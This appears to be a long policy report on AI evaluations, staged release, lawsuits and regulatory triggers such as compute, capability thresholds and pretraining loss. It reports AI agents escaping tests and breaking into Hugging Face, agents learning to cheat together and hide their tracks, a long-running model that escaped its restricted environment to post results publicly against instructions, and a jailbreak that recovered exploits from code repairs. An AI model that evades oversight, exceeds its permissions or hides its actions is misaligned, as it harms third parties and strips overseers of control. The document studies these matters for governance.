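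The connection is much clearer for the lawsuits. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for what autonomous agents do remained an open legal question. In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's law against unfair business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and then covers other incidents, including the Australian database, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

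On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports wider allegations that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs of escape, and that it answered a subpoena with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singled it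 out for a problem every major developer had found.

These lawsuits support the view that incidents can persuade people who aren't moved by scores. OpenAI had publicly treated a model as High risk for cybersecurity in February, five months before the break-in, but the non-profits and Bonta based their cases on what agents had done to other people's computers.

### Did people act on the warning?

On a generous reading, people did act on the 2026 warning, and quickly by the standards of government, unlike the students in Yudkowsky's example, who sat in a smoke-filled room and did nothing. Within four months of OpenAI's disclosure, outside researchers had published an investigation, the White House had got rival companies to sign an accord, and the largest US state had gone to court. Developers also paused some of their work. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish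 within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

On a stricter reading, people reacted to a hacking scandal. The accord is not binding, the FTC had started before OpenAI's disclosure, and the lawsuits may take years to produce an order that changes how anyone trains a model. No government has required a developer to show that its agents will stay inside a test before it runs the next one. The companies still make the most important decisions, including whether to stop a test and how much outsiders may see.

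The public response fits the generous reading for containment and the strict one for alignment. To stop leaks from test environments, OpenAI has introduced tighter network controls and closer monitoring, and others have a strong reason to copy it. The response to the warning that training can teach agents to cheat together and cover their tracks is much weaker. OpenAI has so far only promised to change its training to discourage such behaviour, and better isolation could make the behaviour less visible to outsiders without making it less common.

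## How do evaluations support releasing AI in steps?

OpenAI learned a great deal about its agents from the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident harmed another company. Releasing AI in steps is a way for developers to learn from smaller failures.

The developer first tests the model and uses the results to help decide who gets access and with what safeguards. Those people then use the model for real work while the developer watches for problems. Some of the problems will be ones no tester thought of, partly because models behave differently in tests and in real use. The developer uses what it learns to write new tests and improve the safeguards, and runs the new tests before giving the next group access. If something goes badly wrong, it is much easier to withdraw a model from a few dozen companies than from millions of customers.

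### What an extra step is worth

The invented example can show when the extra step is worthwhile. Suppose a model that passes its test goes to a small group before general release. The delay reduces the value of a safe model from 10 to 9. A dangerous model causes a tenth of the full damage, or −10, while only the small group has it. The developer then notices the danger with probability *d* and withdraws the model. If the developer doesn't notice, it releases the model to everyone, for a total of −100.

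A developer gains more from a limited release when its tests are worse. With a 20 percent chance of danger and a test that is right 90 percent of the time, a limited release adds 1.8*d* − 0.72 to the expected value, where *d* is the fraction it reveals of the dangerous models that passed the test. The release is worthwhile only if *d* is at least 40 percent. If the test catches only 66 percent of dangerous models, like the one with four fairly reliable parts, the release adds about 6.2*d* − 0.72, and revealing 12 percent is enough.

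Releasing to a small group first loses 0.72 if dangerous models do all their damage while only that group has access, or if they behave well until general release. Critics of release in steps think both could happen.

### OpenAI's doctrine

OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect a sudden jump from AI systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. On that view, working with weak models was useful for safety mainly as practice in being careful. OpenAI therefore held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because people might misuse it.

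By 2025 OpenAI expected a series of gradually more useful systems instead. It thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If the risks became unacceptable, it might still limit a model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release tools the AI had developed and keep the AI itself private.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought OpenAI's document tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hard to get for a new model, because a clean test result proves little and nobody has used the model yet. A company that treats this doubt as a reason to release is using the public as its testers. It could instead start with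 a smaller group and still learn from real use, at much lower risk. OpenAI's document is compatible with either policy, so what a developer does with a model that worries it is better evidence of which policy it follows.

### From the first Mythos tests to general release

Anthropic first had such models, which it calls Mythos-class, in February 2026. It offered them only to selected partners, then made one generally available in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave these dates in an October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

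The test results gave Anthropic good reason to be careful with Mythos. Its security team found that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when asked to, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. Mythos had also reached the top of the scale on standard hacking exercises, so the flaws in real software were more useful evidence.

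On 7 April, Anthropic announced that a group of technology and security companies would get a preview version of the model. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners, and says the aim is to give defenders a head start. According to a summary of the model's safety report, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic used classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to monitor the partners for misuse but not to block their requests. Blocking requests about hacking would have prevented much of the work the partners had joined to do.

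The partners' job was to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. Amodei later wrote that many companies secured their systems before models with such skills became widely available. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

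Events in October suggest that a lot of software remained exposed. News of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, leaked a day before the fix was due. Several unrelated incidents happened at the same time, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, called that day probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity. He didn't blame Mythos, and the day might have been worse without Anthropic's project. But a head start for large companies does little to protect small websites whose owners rarely install updates.

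The restricted stage had other weaknesses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Restricting access also limits who can check the developer's claims. Most early reports of what Mythos could do came from Anthropic and its partners, although AISI also tested the model that month.

Anthropic then widened access to more organisations in the US and abroad. It also planned to give many others Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks, through a programme that verifies who they are. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #172*, described as a publicly available Mythos-class model with strong safeguards. According to Amodei, the company had waited until its safeguards against hacking were stronger.

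### The suspension of Fable 5

General release lasted only days. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control rules to cut off access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

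The government was concerned about a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, explains that Fable 5 would refuse to hack a server but would repair security flaws in code a user supplied. The user could then work out the original flaw from the repair and attack anyone still running the old code. He adds that the demonstration found only weaknesses that two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also find easily.

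The administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before it restored access. Mowshowitz thought this was impossible, because a model that can write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. Anthropic could block requests to find insecure code only by making the model much less useful to programmers. He is right that no filter can separate the two skills completely, but building a working attack takes more work than spotting a flaw, so a safeguard that blocks only requests to build attacks can slow an attacker down.

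The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic released successors to both models on 9 November. The episode exposed a weakness in the safeguards that the restricted stage was unlikely to reveal, because Anthropic didn't block its partners' requests during that stage. A limited release tests only the safeguards that are switched on, so to learn whether a filter works, a developer has to test it on users who face the same filter as the public, preferably including some who are trying to get past it.

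### What the delay cost

Amodei says it would have been "much more economically rational" to release Mythos to everyone at once. He thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying, but he doesn't estimate the loss in dollars or customers.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. In NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei says this probably lost the company the lead in consumer AI, while the world "gained a few months".

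Anthropic may have had reasons besides caution for restricting Mythos, though. Bloomberg pointed out that the model was large and expensive to run at a time when Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. Keeping it private also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on its answers. If Anthropic would have had to limit access anyway, it sacrificed less by being cautious than Amodei suggests, and the case is weaker evidence that a company will give up a lead for safety.

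The defenders' head start was also shorter than Anthropic's delay. The delay lasted about four months, from February to June, but only about two months passed between the announcement of the partner programme and general release. Anthropic needed some of the earlier time to test the model and recruit partners. A company that wants to give defenders four months may therefore have to delay release by six months.

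### Danger before the first release

Even a developer that releases a model very carefully can be careless with it before release. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about two months before it announced any outside access. The more slowly companies release their best models, the longer only their own staff can use them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in April that the best models might no longer be public in the way people were used to.

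Much of the harm in 2026 came from models in this position. The break-in at Hugging Face and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during tests, so no decision about public release could have prevented them.

A company can also use the same steps internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the task instructions said to post them on a public website. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted them publicly.

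OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI suspended internal use and built new tests from the failures. It also found that the model tended to forget its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitor examined whole sequences of actions, since each action could look harmless by itself. The monitor could stop the model and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

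The loop worked here as its defenders say it should, although OpenAI published no figures for the improvement. Real use showed a problem that the tests had missed, and the company fixed much of it before more people had access. But OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during hacking tests. The lessons that one part of the company had learned about long-running models had not made another part's tests safe.

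Companies' own policies do not always cover internal use either. Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate to whom Amodei was replying, complained that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy had no binding provisions on internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### What nobody can take back

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day it got the order because customers used the model over the internet and never had its weights. It could not have withdrawn published weights in the same way.

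A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can still release the model in steps, offering it as a service first and publishing the weights last. But watching people use the service won't show what they could do with a modified copy. OpenAI accepts that before sharing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person could feasibly change the model, including by training it further. Testers have to make those changes themselves before the weights are published, because there is no later step in which to correct a mistake.

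Careful release by one company also can't stop others from publishing similar models a few months later, and theft could make a private model public overnight. Even if the weights stay private, some information can't be taken back once it is out. OpenAI quickly took down a post its model had made without authorisation, but other people had already seen the method in it and used it to set new records.

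### Will the lessons still apply?

Learning from one model helps with the next only if the two are similar enough. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "not definitive" for future systems and training methods. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's document is strong if one accepts its assumptions, but strongly disagrees with several of them.

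The long-running model is evidence for both sides. Critics would expect OpenAI's older tests not to carry over to a more persistent model, and they didn't. But OpenAI found this out from failures that did little harm, as defenders would expect. If progress is gradual, each lesson only has to hold until the next step, when the developer can learn new ones.

This reply holds only if the developer sees the failure and can correct it. Both were easy with the long-running model, because users learned from its own messages that it was getting round a security check, and OpenAI could suspend access. A model able to resist correction might behave well at every stage until the developer could no longer withdraw it. Success with weaker models would then give the developer confidence without making the next model safer. In the example, *d* could be high for every model so far and close to zero for the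 first one able to resist correction.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for far more capable ones. Amodei is more hopeful. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and arguing that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. It also reports his warning that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. If both claims are right, developers could learn a lot from their current models, but won't have enough time to do so unless they slow down.

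### Assessing risk before training

Amodei (2026) proposes moving the first step earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require developers to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, as well as before release. Evaluators working inside each company would examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic has begun assessing the risks of its own training and internal use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

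The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build a more capable one. In Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, with an exception for safety, security and alignment work. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety and that no outsider is known to check those decisions.

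The proposal most directly addresses the danger from internal use, because a company would have to justify running a model before its staff or other AI systems depended on it. It could also help prevent theft, since the developer would have to plan its security before there were any weights to steal. Published weights still couldn't be recalled, but an assessment could conclude that a developer shouldn't publish them.

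It does much less to address whether lessons from earlier models transfer to new ones. Before training there is no new model to test, so the assessment has to rely on forecasts and on the behaviour of earlier models, which is the evidence critics distrust. Evaluators who can inspect the training have a better chance of spotting problems. They might have noticed, for example, that OpenAI was sometimes rewarding its agents for probing forbidden routes. The waiting period would then give them a finished model to study, but a model that could hide its faults for 90 days would still pass.

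## Can regulators check and enforce capability thresholds?

Fourth, defenders reply that evaluations give regulators something to check. A law can attach a duty to a test result more easily than to a general worry about AI.

Speed limits work because drivers and police agree on what speed is, the police can measure it without asking the driver, and the law states the fine in advance. A trigger for regulating AI also needs a defined quantity, a measurement that someone other than the developer can make, and a consequence stated in advance.

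Lawmakers and companies have suggested several triggers. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Another is capability thresholds, the levels of ability stated in safety frameworks. A third is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A mandatory waiting period would make a developer wait a fixed time before using a new model to build better ones.

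| Trigger | Defined quantity | Outside measurement | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, a number of operations | Mostly, from records of chips, power and running time | Duties to assess risks, publish plans and report incidents, but no automatic stop |
| Capability thresholds | Usually words that need interpreting | Partly, if the developer gives testers enough access | Mostly whatever the developer has promised |
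| Pretraining loss | Yes for one developer's text and method, but no shared version exists | Not yet | A proposed halt until monitoring improves, with no penalty |
| Mandatory waiting period | The number of days is clear, but which models count is not | Yes, for an evaluator who can see the company's internal records | A proposed ban on using the model to improve later ones |

None of them passes every test. Existing laws use training compute to decide which companies have duties, then leave those companies to write most of the capability thresholds.

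### What the law requires now

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply this label to models below the threshold.

The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige anyone to stop, but the Commission can run its own tests on the model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

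The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they are complying, introduces capability thresholds. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable risk levels based mainly on what a model can do. They define those levels themselves and commit not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Officials review these capability thresholds, whereas European legislators set the compute threshold directly.

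California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes their own capability thresholds and their approach to internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

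New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model. Large developers must publish their own safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the largest California fine for one violation would be 0.01 percent of turnover, compared with 3 percent in the EU. Neither state requires a developer to stop when its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The developer has to stop only if its own framework says so, so a weaker framework gives the state less to enforce.

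### Promises that nobody can prove a company broke

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers themselves specify in advance which capabilities count. To examine how specific those commitments were, Stelling and her co-authors graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

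The scores are low partly because the standard of comparison is aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the gap isn't due to missing science.

The detailed findings matter more to a regulator than the totals. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining a measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it wasn't clear who had the final say. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards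 without any company breaking its own framework.

An official can check whether a company kept a promise to halt training when a model solves eight of ten specified tasks, but a promise to consider a halt if the risk becomes severe is almost impossible to break. Fining companies for violating their frameworks therefore gives them a reason to make vague promises. The study also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation, and concluded that the frameworks were better at helping companies improve their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

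Even if a regulator wrote the thresholds itself, it would still have to decide whether to believe a result that fell below them. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes requiring developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend each one. For example, they might have to explain why their threat model, proxy tasks and elicitation were good enough. Development would have to halt if the evaluation showed unacceptable danger, or if the developer couldn't adequately justify the assumptions.

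Under a simple threshold, a developer that tests carelessly is more likely to get a low score and be allowed to continue. Barnett and Thiergart's rule would remove that advantage by making careless testing itself grounds for a halt.

However, they also think many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified. A strict regulator would therefore have to halt much of frontier development at once, in effect imposing a pause until developers could justify their assumptions. A lenient regulator would accept weak justifications. "Adequately justified" needs as much interpretation as "severe", although an outside official would now interpret it and could see the developer's reasoning.

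### Counting operations

A training compute threshold comes closest to a road speed limit, because officials can estimate compute from physical facts. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40 percent busy. Together they do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a training run using all of them would cross the EU's threshold after about two weeks and California's after about 145 days. An inspector could do the same calculation for a real developer with purchase records and electricity bills, but would still need the company's logs to find out how much of the work went into one model.

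A model's danger depends on what it can do, though, and compute only measures the resources used to train it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their laws on the assumption that ever larger pretraining runs would produce the most advanced models. Developers were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers.

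By the end of 2026, Anthropic had evidence from its own models that California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, designed to cover the most dangerous models, was too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, the year's best-known warning shot, outside regulation.

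When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, though he can't see its rivals' figures.

Even the lower line would go out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year (an invented rate), a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ after about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the line to cover equally capable models. Compute is still an easy way to decide which developers to examine, as long as nobody treats a model below the line as safe.

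### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to measure something closer to ability. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and actions, to teach it to solve problems and work as an assistant. Loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss. Loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of another error measure, perplexity.

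A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent, for example, would have a loss of about 0.69. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent (assuming the usual natural logarithms). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40 percent, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8, or above 45 percent.

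Pachocki associates these seemingly small improvements with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning, which led to today's reasoning models. As losses fell below 0.8, models gained abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that he calls transformative. OpenAI began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

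He favors using loss partly because it stays useful longer than other tests. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 were mostly saturated by the time of GPT-4, while loss has remained informative. A limit on loss would also apply to a model whatever unexpected abilities it had, so no one would have to guess which dangerous skill will appear next.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and become harder to audit for misalignment. Developers would therefore agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

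However, that ignorance makes it hard to choose a limit. A limit of 0.70 may be too strict if the next dangerous ability appears at 0.65, and too loose if it appears at 0.73. OpenAI could match its past models' losses to their abilities only after it had built them. Loss also can't reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects ever smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach that floor, which would mean that a measurement error too small to matter today could hide a large jump in ability later.

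### Whose text, and whose tokens?

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurement because it uses the company's private code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. Publishing it would let others check the figures, but the text might then leak into future models' training data and make their losses look better than they should.

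Companies also divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz identifies this as one reason their figures are hard to compare. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80, and a second predicts the same text equally well overall but divides it into 20 percent fewer tokens. The second model has the same total error averaged over fewer tokens, so its loss is 1.00, which looks slightly worse than GPT-3.5's.

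Regulators could fix this by calculating loss per character and testing each model on a secret set of text before its later training. Outsiders could then check the loss, but they would need access to an unfinished model, which developers guard closely. The choice of text would still matter, because software code would be a poor test of a model trained mainly on biology papers.

### Anthropic's reply

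Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it can't detect improvements from reinforcement learning.

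He compares loss with a capability score based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The figures for several OpenAI models appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score used by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

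A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. A loss limit would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

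Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't capture advances made after pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. He thinks later training brings out abilities that pretraining has made possible. If so, GPT-4.5 might have warranted the stricter treatment, because more reinforcement learning could have turned its better predictions into skills that o3 lacked. But o3 shows that a model can gain 22 points with almost no change in loss. A safe limit would have to allow for the most that later training could add, and neither company claims to know how much that is.

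Kaplan also worries that if regulators restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on his reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI's agents had also learned to look for forbidden routes partly because training sometimes rewarded them for it. A loss limit could therefore slow pretraining progress while encouraging more reinforcement learning, which has already contributed to these problems.

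### When developers train towards the number

A limit on loss would give some developers a reason to keep their models' loss high. According to Kaplan, a developer could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, for example by adjusting how it trains the model, and this would cost almost nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to target it. Pachocki takes some comfort from the fact that research teams have worked hard to improve loss for years without making it useless as a measure, but those teams were all trying to lower it.

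Capability tests have the same weakness. Developers normally want high scores because they impress customers. If a high score forced them to stop, they would have a reason to choose tests on which the model scores lower, or to put less effort into bringing out its abilities. Even without cheating, a team could decide in good faith that it had tried hard enough and stop testing before it found a better method.

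Compliance with compute limits is harder to fake, but developers can easily work around the limits by finding more efficient algorithms, which produce a stronger model with the same compute. A regulator could hardly forbid this, because improving algorithms is ordinary good engineering.

Kaplan's answer is to track pretraining loss alongside capability scores for finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. In the example above, a rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. To evade it, a company would have to keep two quite different measures within their limits. But more triggers also produce more false alarms, which companies might use to argue that the whole system was too strict.

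It would also help if the regulator kept part of the test set secret, replaced it regularly and chose its own testers. The less a developer knows about the exact test, the more it has to control the capability itself. This is less fair to developers, because a company planning an expensive training run has good reason to want to know beforehand what would make officials stop it.

### A limit with no penalty

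OpenAI's leaders backed Pachocki's approach on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards.

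Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for thresholds, and call it their closest approximation of a model's IQ. But perplexity doesn't compare a model with people, so it can't by itself show how far superintelligence has surpassed them. Their main condition for passing the first threshold, that people can monitor the model, also needs a definition, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitor must catch. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they acknowledge applying the standards would take some judgement.

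The largest gap is the lack of stated penalties. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious developers don't lose out to careless ones, but the careless ones have the least reason to obey a limit that carries no penalty. The White House accord has the same weakness.

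### Power to test and power to block

Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing, published the same day, proposes federal legislation instead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called in June for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He now sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

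Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. Evaluators embedded in the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. These measures directly address the limits of measuring models from outside, because an evaluator inside the company could see an unfinished model, read the training logs and notice if a team had stopped trying to get a higher score.

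Amodei would also let the government block commercial releases, training runs and internal use if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined process so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees many problems with giving the government this power but supports it, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work would be worse. But he doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

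The June order that suspended Fable 5 illustrates his point. It took effect the day Anthropic received it, yet people still argued about whether the jailbreak behind it was a serious danger. A published threshold would have given both sides something more definite to argue about, but it wouldn't have settled whether a model that repairs insecure code was helping attackers.

Amodei considers two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. The law could cap the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without suitable safeguards. He prefers thresholds, which an agency would set, while Lifland prefers caps. Computing operations are easier to measure than dangerous capabilities, which favours caps, but inspectors would need to know which chips were being used for research and which were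 being used to serve customers. A cap would also slow harmless models along with dangerous ones, while a threshold could exempt the harmless ones if the tests were good enough to identify them.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that following the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Any fixed threshold will miss some dangers, and if passing the test gave developers immunity, they would have little reason to look for problems the test didn't cover.

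### Can a calendar replace a threshold?

Regulators can check a waiting period more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could extend it. An embedded evaluator could check the date training ended and the records of who used the model afterwards.

But the rule still needs a capability threshold, because someone has to decide how large a gain counts as significant. Suppose the law required a wait after any gain of ten or more points on an agreed index. A developer could avoid the wait by releasing three updates that each added four points, for a total gain of twelve. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every update with the last model that had completed a waiting period, rather than with the previous update. They would also need a rule for models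 whose training has no clear end.

The resulting delay to superintelligence might be shorter or longer than the wait itself. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each wait can add to the delay, but the company can continue its research during the wait with its best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

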